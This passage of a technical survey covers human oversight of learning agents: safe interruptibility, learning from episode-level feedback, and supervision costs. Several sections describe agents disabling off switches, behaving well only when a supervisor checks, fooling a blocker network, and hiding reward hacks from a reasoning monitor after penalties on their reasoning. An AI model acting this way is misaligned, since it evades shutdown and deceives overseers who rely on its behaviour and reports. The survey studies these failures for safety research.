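Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to stop interruptions from affecting what an agent learns, even without a bonus or penalty. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If half of the outdoor jobs earn nothing, their average reward falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

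They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning, the update in which the critic uses the highest Q-value in the next state, has this property. The maximum does not depend on who chooses the next action, so an override does not change it. A related rule, Sarsa, uses the action that the system actually carries out next:

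Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the person replaces a′ with something less rewarding, the value of the previous step falls. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5. One option earns 0.9 at every step, for a return of 1.8. A better option would earn 1 at every step, for a return of 2, but it leads to a state where the person may force an action that earns 0. If the chance of this is at least one half, the second option's return is at most 1.75, and a Sarsa agent avoids it.

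Safe Sarsa fixes this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the person then does something else, which makes it safely interruptible. Q-OIL's task critic also draws its next action from the agent's policy, but the proof of safe interruptibility does not directly apply to it because that policy learns partly from a bonus.

The proofs also show why many methods let credit pass across a takeover. Q-learning assumes that the agent will act as well as possible from the next state on, so if the person can succeed from there, the agent eventually can too. PACT and ForceRFT deal with the period before the agent has learned to do so.

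But safe interruptibility solves a different problem from reward correction. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is already right, so an interruption should not change the agent's aims. If the reward is wrong, this indifference preserves the error, which is why takeovers under HIL-SERL would not fix the spinning agent. Correcting the error requires the person's actions to change the objective without giving the agent a reason to seek or avoid takeovers. ITERS and PBRR avoid this conflict because people judge recordings instead of overriding the agent while it trains.

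### Learning rules that resist or exploit it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to other kinds of override. Its modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus the probability P(a | π, s) that the system carries out action a when the agent has policy π in state s. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation and blocks it in reality if it misbehaved in the test.

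An agent can avoid such overrides by moving to states where they are less likely, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, which may mean behaving well only when the supervisor is checking.

Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which an agent can seek or dodge takeovers. The agent chooses between a simulation and the real task, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it did not choose. In the simulation, doing the job properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, doing the job properly earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy does in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent earns −3.

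| Learning rule | Next action used in learning | What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | Enters the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets stopped | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually carried out | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
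| Evolution strategies | None, since whole policies compete on total reward | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance. An agent that does the job properly in both places would earn 1.8, which is less than an agent earns by deceiving the supervisor. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table.

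Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which matches Safe Sarsa, arguably preferable here despite their low scores, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep the ones that score well, hide the error.

In another small grid, agents trained with evolution strategies or Empirical Sarsa disabled an off switch, while those trained with the other two rules left it alone. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. A third grid contained a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made the agent's later actions erratic. Agents trained with evolution strategies or Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, while those trained with the other two rules drank it.

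A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If the program stores the action the agent intended and treats the drunken stumble as its consequence, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. If the program stores the action carried out, Q-learning ignores the interference. Takeovers need the second kind of record, because storing the agent's rejected action with the outcome of the person's driving would teach the agent that its mistake had worked.

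Particular learning rules therefore make an agent indifferent to overrides, but reward maximisation in general does not. *Discovering Agents* (2022) analyses the same model with causal diagrams and concludes that an agent generally gets less reward if it ignores what it knows about how people override it.

### From proofs to real supervisors

The proofs for Q-learning assume a finite number of states and an agent that repeatedly tries every action in every state. For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong allow the system to ignore the person's signal occasionally, with a probability that shrinks over time. This would be unacceptable in a car heading for a wall. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a related practical problem in which people step in too readily, which can leave a robot with little experience of its own limits.

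The proofs also assume that the reward does not depend on the override. RLIF and Res-HIL deliberately break this assumption. Under RLIF's reward, even a perfect Q-learner would disable an off switch if that prevented takeovers, because it would avoid the −1 penalty. Res-HIL's small, capped penalty weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

None of this happened in the robot experiments. The robots had no obvious way to disable the person's controls, and they succeeded in trials without help, which shows that they had learned the tasks and not just how to avoid takeovers. But success rates and hours of human control would not reveal a robot that misbehaves only where its supervisor cannot see it.

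In one earlier experiment, an agent learned to defeat its overseer, although that overseer was a program. Langlois and Everitt cite this 2018 work by Saunders and colleagues, in which a network learned to block the agent's dangerous actions and the agent then learned to produce inputs that fooled the network.

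## What one verdict per episode can and cannot teach

Judging recordings avoids the problems of takeovers, but one verdict covers a whole episode, which may have hundreds of steps. Whether the agent can work out which steps were at fault depends on the form of the verdict and the variety of the episodes. The reviewer also misses some failures, because they are rare or because the recording doesn't show them.

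### One equation per episode

Without discounting, an episode's return depends only on how often each kind of step occurs in it. If n(s, a) is the number of times the agent takes action a in state s, then

return = Σ n(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. (With discounting, a visit at step t counts for γᵗ instead of 1.) The recording supplies the counts. If the person also reports the true return, only the step rewards are unknown, and each episode gives one equation for them.

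Suppose a delivery robot moves over tiles and carpet and sometimes turns, and nobody has told it what each kind of step is worth.

| Episode | Tile steps | Carpet steps | Turns | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −6 |

The first episode implies that a tile step is worth −1. In the second, two carpet steps and two turns are worth −4 together, so one of each is worth −2. Carpet could account for all of that, turning could, or each could be worth −1. The third episode has a turn but no carpet, and its total is 2 lower than the first's, so a turn is worth −2 and a carpet step is worth 0.

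After only two episodes, the robot could easily have wrongly attributed the extra cost to the carpet. Given a choice between a route with four tile steps and three carpet steps and a route with four tile steps and two turns, it would then have chosen the one with turns, which has a true cost of 8, over the one with carpet, which has a true cost of 4.

More recordings help only if they mix the steps in new proportions. An episode with four tile steps, four carpet steps and four turns would total −12 under every explanation that fits the first two episodes, so the robot would learn nothing from it. If the robot always turns when it crosses carpet, even a thousand recordings can't separate the effect of carpet from the effect of turning. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every possible route combines carpet and turns in the same way, because each route then has the same return under every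 explanation.

A written reward can reduce the number of unknowns. If the designer's formula is right about tiles and turns, the second episode alone is enough to determine the value of carpet. This is a reason to learn a correction term instead of a whole reward, although the program still has to work out which parts of the formula are correct.

### Learning from the total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that observes its states and actions but receives only a noisy total reward for each episode. Their program estimates the reward for each step by least squares, finding the values whose predicted totals are closest to the observed ones.

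The agent also has to seek out informative episodes. One version of the algorithm adds a bonus to policies whose returns are still uncertain, but finding the policy that maximizes return plus bonus is generally intractable. Another version uses Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were correct. If the delivery robot can't tell the penalty for crossing carpet from the penalty for turning, the noise will sometimes make the carpet penalty look small, and a trip across carpet may then supply the missing equation.

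In all these versions, regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, as in PBRR's bound. Seeing only totals makes the factor in front of √K larger. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode, and each step reward lies between 0 and 1. The transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

| What the agent receives | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound is informative |
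|---|---|---|
| A reward after every step | H√(SAK) | 200 |
| Totals and the transitions (intractable version) | SAH√K | 40,000 |
| Totals and the transitions (Thompson sampling) | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 8 million |
| Totals only (Thompson sampling) | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K | 40 billion |

The last column gives the bounds for a 5 by 5 grid with four orientations, two actions and 50-step episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can lose at most 50 per episode, so a bound over K episodes is informative only once it falls below 50K.

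The fair comparison is between the first and last rows, because the agent has to learn the transitions in both. The gap is very large, but these are worst-case limits, and real agents may learn much faster. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(SA) in the gap to Thompson sampling, which they used to make the calculation tractable, and they leave open how much better another algorithm could do.

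Policy-gradient methods can work without step rewards. They credit every action in an episode with the episode's total reward and average over many episodes to cancel the undeserved credit. According to Efroni and colleagues, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H when exploration is difficult.

Episode totals suit objectives that an instrument can measure, such as travel time or fuel. Few people could watch a drive and put a number on its true return.

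### Learning from "good" or "bad"

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, ask for less. The person only calls each episode good or bad, and the probability of a good verdict is

P(good) = σ(w · φ(τ)).

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, φ(τ) is a known list of d features of the whole episode, and w contains their unknown weights.

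The agent in this theory tries to get good verdicts, which isn't quite the same as maximising the score w · φ. Suppose one policy always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 2.5, but it gets a good verdict only 75% of the time, compared with 88% for the first. The best action can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode, because a later mistake barely lowers the chance of a good verdict when that chance is already very high.

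Over N episodes, the main part of the regret bound is

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N.

B is an upper limit on the length of w, and κ measures how flat σ becomes at the most extreme scores. When B is 5, κ is about 150. Chatterji and colleagues find that their rate has extra factors in H, S and κ compared with the best possible rate for step-by-step rewards.

The dependence on d can be much worse than any of these. If every combination of state, action and time step in the 5 by 5 grid has its own feature, d is 10,000 and the term √d · d³ is 10¹⁴. An agent can lose at most one good verdict per episode, so the bound would be uninformative for the first 10²⁸ episodes. With three features, the term would be about 47. The theorem shows that an agent can learn from good-or-bad verdicts, but a short list of relevant features matters a great deal. The explanations in ITERS, which let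 a person name what was wrong, are one way to get such a list.

Another obstacle is that computing the policy the algorithm tries next may be difficult. Chatterji and colleagues also give an efficient version of the algorithm, with a slightly worse rate, for features that add up over the steps and that the agent can explore sufficiently.

### Splitting the episode into segments

A person could also judge an episode in parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and compares two kinds of feedback. In one, the person gives each segment a thumbs-up with probability σ(the segment's return). In the other, the agent receives each segment's return with noise.

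The number of segments greatly affects how well thumbs-up-or-down verdicts distinguish policies. Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth up to 0.1 each, and one policy earns 9 while a better one earns 10. A reviewer who judges whole episodes approves of the first 99.988% of the time and the second 99.995% of the time, so thousands of verdicts would barely distinguish them. If the reviewer instead judges ten segments separately, the returns per segment are 0.9 and 1, and the approval rates are 71.1% and 73.1%, a difference that is still small but roughly 260 times as large.

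Du and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible step reward, and that no algorithm can do much better. In the example, the factor falls from 148 for whole episodes to 1.65 for ten segments. Judging each of the 100 steps separately would take ten times as many verdicts as judging ten segments and would lower the factor only to 1.05.

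Splitting the episode hardly helps when the feedback is a numerical return. Du and colleagues show that the best achievable regret then doesn't depend on m. A total keeps rising as behaviour improves, while the approval rate levels off near 100%. Du and colleagues also improve the bound for whole-episode totals by a factor of √H when the agent knows the transitions, which would lower the 40,000 episodes in the table to 800.

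*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments with 1 to 24 segments per episode. Its theory also favours segments of equal length, because the longest ones flatten the approval rate most. Equal lengths may be inconvenient for annotators, however. Du and colleagues suggest that annotators could rate one manoeuvre at a time, such as parking or passing through an intersection, and manoeuvres differ in length.

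The theory assumes the reviewer's standard is fixed. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people instead grade behaviour against what they have come to expect. A reviewer used to returns of 9.5 might reject the episode worth 9 and approve the one worth 10, which would make whole-episode verdicts more informative than the theory predicts. But the same episode might then get different verdicts in different weeks, and a program that doesn't account for this would treat the change as noise.

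### When totals are nearly as good as step rewards

The early bounds for learning from episode totals assume simple reward models. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) allows much more general ones, such as those a neural network can represent. Developers of language models face the same question, because they can grade either the final answer or each step of the reasoning.

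They find that an agent learning only from each episode's total reward needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method that sees the reward at each step, provided the environment has low coverability. Coverability is the smallest number C for which one fixed mixture of states and actions includes every state-action pair at least 1/C as often as any policy visits it. If all policies pass through the same few situations, C is small. The result also requires the candidate rewards and value functions to include close approximations of the true ones. Under similar conditions, it extends to comparisons between episodes.

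How the agent uses the totals matters too. Chen and colleagues construct a small example in which the obvious approach, fitting a reward to the totals and then training on it as if it were correct, never finds the best policy. Every episode has two steps, and only the second involves a meaningful choice, between left and right.

| Reward function | First step | Then left | Then right | Total for left | Total for right |
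|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only gone right has seen totals of 0.39, which fit both functions equally well. If it adopts the wrong one, it keeps going right, so it never gets the evidence that going left would provide against that function. RRM had a similar problem in the tomato grid, where the agent never explored the top half.

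The remedy is to choose the reward function and the policy together, picking the pair with the highest predicted reward among those that fit the data. Here the true reward function assigns 0.40 to going left, so the agent tries it, receives 0.40 and can rule out the wrong function. The mistake reduced the reward by only 0.01 per episode, but a larger error could go unnoticed in the same way in a reward model fitted to whole-episode verdicts.

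In other environments, totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that resembles a game of hot and cold. The agent picks a direction a in a space with d dimensions, and an unknown direction v is the target. The closeness c = a · v is 1 for a perfect guess. The rewards are

- first step: [max(c − b, 0) + c + 1] / 3
- second step: [1 − c] / 3

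The constant b is so high that the first term is zero for every candidate except the target. With step rewards, the agent sees c after every guess and can tell whether it is getting closer to the target, so the number of episodes it needs grows roughly with d². If the agent sees only the total reward, the two c terms cancel and every wrong guess earns exactly 2/3. The agent then has to try the candidates one by one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. When d is 100, the construction allows about 640 million candidates.

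This is consistent with the positive result, because coverability in the task is as large as the number of candidates. The cancellation is also exact by design, and an agent that never finds the target loses only about 0.11 per episode. Still, partial cancellation is easy to imagine in practice. For example, a driver may save ten seconds by speeding and lose them at the next traffic light, so the journey time doesn't show the speeding.

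### Failures that rarely appear

All these methods need the bad behaviour to occur in an episode that somebody reviews. If a failure occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance that 100 randomly chosen episodes all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. A reviewer needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For rare failures, the number needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so a failure that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes. These numbers assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer overlooks one in five, the 1% failure requires 373 episodes instead of 299.

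One round of PBRR's traffic experiment used 19 episodes from the trained policy. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes would have only a 17% chance of appearing among them. One example may not be enough, since it can fit several explanations, as the delivery robot's second episode did. Collecting ten examples of such a failure would take 1,000 episodes on average.

Even if the failure doesn't occur in 300 episodes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would have about ten failures a day.

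Reviewing the highest-scoring episodes, as ITERS does, can improve these odds considerably, because reward hacking scores well. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 episodes contain an exploit that lifts their return above that of every normal episode. The top ten would then all be exploits, whereas ten random episodes would have less than a 10% chance of including any. Training is likely to make the exploit more common, and this kind of review lets the person object before it dominates. Since the written reward is high for these episodes and the person's verdict is low, each verdict also reveals a large error in the formula.

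But the ranking helps only with failures that raise the written reward. If breaking a vase doesn't affect the written reward, episodes with broken vases are scattered throughout the ranking. A failure that lowers the written reward, such as an occasional crash, moves an episode further down. A reviewer who also watches some random episodes can catch both kinds, but only at the slow rates above.

### How many verdicts a safe reward might need

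A good-or-bad verdict carries at most one bit of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on how many bits about the true reward a designer must convey before a very capable agent can safely maximise the result:

bits ≥ D / p.

Each outcome has an average probability, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. The highest of these averages is p. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between the level of true reward that counts as safe and the level an agent would reach by maximising an arbitrary reward. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer would then have to convey at least 2.3 million bits, which would take at least 2.3 million verdicts if they were the only source of information.

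The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but real preferences have more structure. Someone who objects to four turns in one corner of a grid will object to them in the other corners too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and they argue that the requirement could remain enormous. Their argument covers a special case in which each group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

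The theorem also concerns a reward that the designer fixes without information about the particular environment. In PBRR and ITERS, the person sees what the agent does in its actual environment, so they need to judge only the outcomes it reaches. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn human preferences as a possible remedy. They also show that even a reward based on few bits of information can be useful if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. This fits Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' advice to train new policies for no longer than policies were trained during the repair.

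### What the reviewer cannot see

Reviewing more episodes eventually exposes a rare failure, but not one that looks like success. In an example from OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from Human Preferences*, people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

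Clips of a real grasp and a fake one looked alike from that camera angle and received the same verdicts, so no number of them could have separated the two. The fake was presumably easier to learn, and the robot didn't need any notion of deceiving people to learn it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a reviewer who sees only part of an episode judges it by its expected return over everything that could have happened out of view. Training then maximises this estimate instead of the true return.

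In the blocked-ramp example, suppose the camera shows only the main carriageway. Merging slows the traffic a little and has a true return of 8, which the reviewer judges correctly. Blocking the ramp keeps the traffic smooth and has a true return of 2. When the reviewer sees smooth traffic, they think there is a 90% chance that nobody is waiting, which would be worth 10, and a 10% chance that a car is stuck, which would be worth 2. They therefore judge the return to be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. This is higher than the 8 for merging, so the agent learns to block the ramp.

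Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest judged return doesn't have the highest true return, it must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It may make the reviewer overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may make the reviewer underestimate it less while earning a lower true return, which they call overjustification. This follows because the judged return equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy with a lower true return can match or beat the best policy's judged return only by increasing the first error or reducing the second.

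Blocking the ramp is deceptive inflation, with an overestimate of 7.2. As an example of overjustification, suppose blocking is impossible and the car can merge early, off camera, for a true return of 9. The reviewer doesn't see the merge and judges the episode at 7. Merging later, on camera, has a true return of 8, and the reviewer judges it at 8. The agent therefore merges later, where the reviewer can see it, and loses 1 point of true return.

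A program can sometimes undo the error if it has an accurate model of what the reviewer saw and believed. In the ramp example, it could solve 9.2 = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1x and find that a blocked ramp is worth x = 2. This requires the value of a clear ramp, taken from other episodes, and the 10% chance the reviewer gave to the ramp being blocked. If the program uses 50% instead, the solution is 8.4, and blocking again looks better than merging. Adding a second camera on the ramp would be simpler than modeling the reviewer's beliefs, and Lang and colleagues show that in other cases even a perfect model of those beliefs leaves the true return undetermined.

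### When training changes what the reviewer can read

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a training run in which the reasoning affected the training signal. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
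|---|---|---|
| Solutions with signs of reward hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Signs of hacking in the solutions became more common, even though talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was hacking less.

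The number of hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning fell by much less than 61%. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, the reasoning mentioned about 89. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end, and the reasoning mentioned about 80 of them. Mentioned hacks therefore fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The much larger drop in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention, or described them in other words.

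Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can easily reward it for leaving shortcuts out. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point, but mentioning it in the reasoning loses 2. An honest solution then earns 0, an admitted shortcut −1 and an unmentioned one +1. Training therefore favours the unmentioned shortcut, just as it favoured the fake grasp that looked real from the camera's angle.

Google also examined a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't establish that the pressure caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because an agent may find more shortcuts during training anyway. The figures also don't show that the model intended to conceal anything. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages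 don't indicate how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts or leaves them out of its reasoning.

A developer can avoid this pressure by basing the verdict only on the solution, even if a monitor also reads the reasoning. This protects the reasoning as evidence only against direct pressure, and the reviewer then has to recognise a shortcut from the result alone, which is harder.

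## What supervision costs and how to need less of it

More complete feedback takes more human time, because catching rare failures requires more episodes and exposing hidden ones requires more cameras. Most papers on these methods report only one measure of this effort, either the number of judgements a person made or the number of steps they controlled. Neither covers the time they spent watching without doing anything, or how tired they became.

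| Method and task | Published count | What else a person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ITERS, highway | 123 marks | Watch 500 episodes |
| PBRR, traffic | 361 choices per round | Watch 38 episodes per round |
| ICoPro, Boxing | 2,000 corrections | Watch 50,000 steps and know the better action |
| PVP, driving | 14,600 steps of steering | Watch another 25,400 steps, ready to take over |

Simulated supervisors produced the first three counts, while people did the steering for PVP. PVP's session took about 67 minutes, including the time people spent watching, and PBRR's choices would take about an hour at ten seconds each. The two counts therefore differ by a factor of 40 but represent roughly the same amount of time. A reviewer can also take breaks between recordings, while a safety driver has to watch continuously.

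Even for the same method, the share of steps that people control varies between studies. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people controlled 34.3% of the steps on average when robots were trained with HIL-SERL. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.0%. The two papers share several authors, a model of robot arm and a type of controller. Their tasks only partly overlap, but the figures also differ on shared tasks, at 30.5% and 63.1% for wiping a whiteboard and 49.8% and 76.6% for folding a towel. The operators may simply have had different habits in taking control.

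Researchers rarely measure fatigue. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives tiredness, uneven reaction times and labour costs as reasons to replace the operator, but its comparisons cover training time and success. The stress ratings for PVP came from only five students.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to measure the time an overseer spends watching. They wanted agents to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe, meaning an action the overseer would not accept even at the start of training. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

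For four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would err toward blocking safe actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones.

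Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Agents playing Road Runner exploit a flaw in its scoring by dying at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the Coyote catch it there, in a position that looked unlike most of the Blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, which was probably the most useful human work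 in the study, because the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The Blocker has to keep running even after the agent behaves well. In a comparison without it, agents received large penalties for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agent avoided the forbidden zone for so long that its network forgot what it had learned about the zone and had to relearn it.

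Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only every 100,000 observations or so, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a supervisor therefore takes much longer when the agent is already well-behaved. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

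Agents have since become much faster to train. HIL-SERL's robots mostly needed one to two and a half hours, and Lin and colleagues' needed 29 to 131 minutes, so one person can watch a whole run. But these robots start from demonstrations and work on short tasks in which success is easy to recognise, and their developers did not require zero catastrophes. Faster learning can also worsen the problem of rare examples, as Saunders and colleagues point out, because the agent soon stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs as training data.

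### When an answer is worth its price

A program can also decide when to request feedback. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees the reward for a step only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Unseen rewards still count towards its return. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000. If two treatments look almost equal after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money.

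Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day and can take either a corridor, worth 5, or a shortcut across a carpet. The shortcut is worth 3 if the owner minds about the carpet and 6 if not, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The owner can tell the robot which is right after seeing it cross the carpet once, but answering takes time worth 20 to the owner.

A robot that never asks takes the corridor, because the shortcut is worth only 4.5 on average. A robot that asks on the first day earns 4.5 on average for that trip and pays 20. From then on it takes the better route, which is worth 5 or 6 with equal probability. Over E days, the two strategies earn

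- never asking: 5E
- asking on the first day: 4.5 − 20 + 5.5(E − 1) = 5.5E − 21.

Asking is worthwhile if more than 42 days remain. It gains 29 over 100 days and loses 6 over 30 days. Waiting to ask only shortens the period in which the answer is useful. Krueger and colleagues conclude that in problems with a single choice per round, such as this one, the best strategy is to request feedback for a while and then stop permanently.

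The decision is harder when answers are unreliable. If the owner's answer is right only 60% of the time, one favourable answer raises the shortcut's estimated value from 4.5 to 4.8, which is still less than 5, so an agent that considers only the next answer will assign it no value. But two favourable answers would raise the estimate to about 5.1 and change the route. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers it would take to change the agent's choice, and compare the total cost of asking with the expected loss from deciding now.

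The usual exploration methods fail when an agent must accept a penalty to observe a reward. Thompson sampling, for example, plans as if its sampled rewards were correct, so it has no reason to query. Q-learning assigns every action a lower value with a query than without one. Schulze and Evans instead have the agent simulate possible answers to a query and what it would do after each. This was close to optimal in small problems, but they found obstacles to using it in larger ones.

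Some rewards are not worth buying at any price. If both of the robot's routes end in the same lift, the value of the lift can't affect its choice. Krueger and colleagues use this idea in a rule for how often to query a step:

queries = k × episodes remaining × gain per episode from knowing the reward / price.

The constant k sets how readily the agent asks. In a ten-state test where the agent could not avoid most of the states, this rule did better than rules that treated every state alike. In another test, the rule made the agent ask too often and did worse.

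Correcting a bad reward this way is difficult because answers are valuable only to an agent that is uncertain about its reward. If the spinning agent were certain of its written reward, it would calculate that asking gains nothing. The designer also has to set the penalty for asking in the same units as the reward, which adds another weight to get wrong.

### When the supervisor leaves the room

Sometimes feedback is unavailable. A monitored Markov decision process represents this by adding a monitor with its own states and actions. At each step, the agent receives either a reward or the symbol ⊥, which means it can't observe the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it then receives a penalty. The monitor's state could also be the battery level of a measuring device or the location of an expert.

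*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a case in which the supervisor leaves and the agent stops seeing rewards. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. It is therefore a mistake to record the missing rewards as 0 instead of ⊥ (unobserved). If the supervisor deducts 1 for every turn, turning will seem to carry no penalty whenever they are out. RLIF has the same weakness when its supervisor isn't watching.

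Recording ⊥ avoids the false approval, but the agent must then infer the missing rewards from steps that somebody saw, which is not always possible. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if its rewards are never observable. The same difficulty arises locally on a ramp that no camera covers.

### Letting the agent call for help

A supervisor could do other work if the agent reliably called for help. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method by Ryan Hoque and colleagues, requests a takeover when the current state seems novel or risky. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compares ThriftyDAgger with PVP and the paper's own method, PPL, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table shows how many steps the expert steered during training and the agent's success rate afterwards.

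| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steering by people | Success | Steering by a simulated expert | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | The agent | 3,200 | 45% | 2,900 | 49% |
| PVP | The supervisor | 4,900 | 46% | 2,500 | 56% |
| PPL | The supervisor, who sees a forecast | 2,900 | 76% | 1,200 | 80% |

Each run had 10,000 steps, except for PPL with the simulated expert, which had 6,000. When people supervised, ThriftyDAgger needed about a third less steering than PVP to reach the same success rate. With the simulated expert, ThriftyDAgger needed more steering than PVP and did worse, so the reduction may depend on the supervisor.

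The new risk is that an agent is wrong but doesn't call for help. A ramp where a car has parked a thousand times is familiar to it, and if the car estimates risk from the written reward, it will also rate the ramp as safe.

### Using one correction several times

PPL lets the person decide when to take over but shows them a forecast. Once a second, the program predicts where the car will go if the agent repeats its current action for ten steps, and draws the path on the screen. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash.

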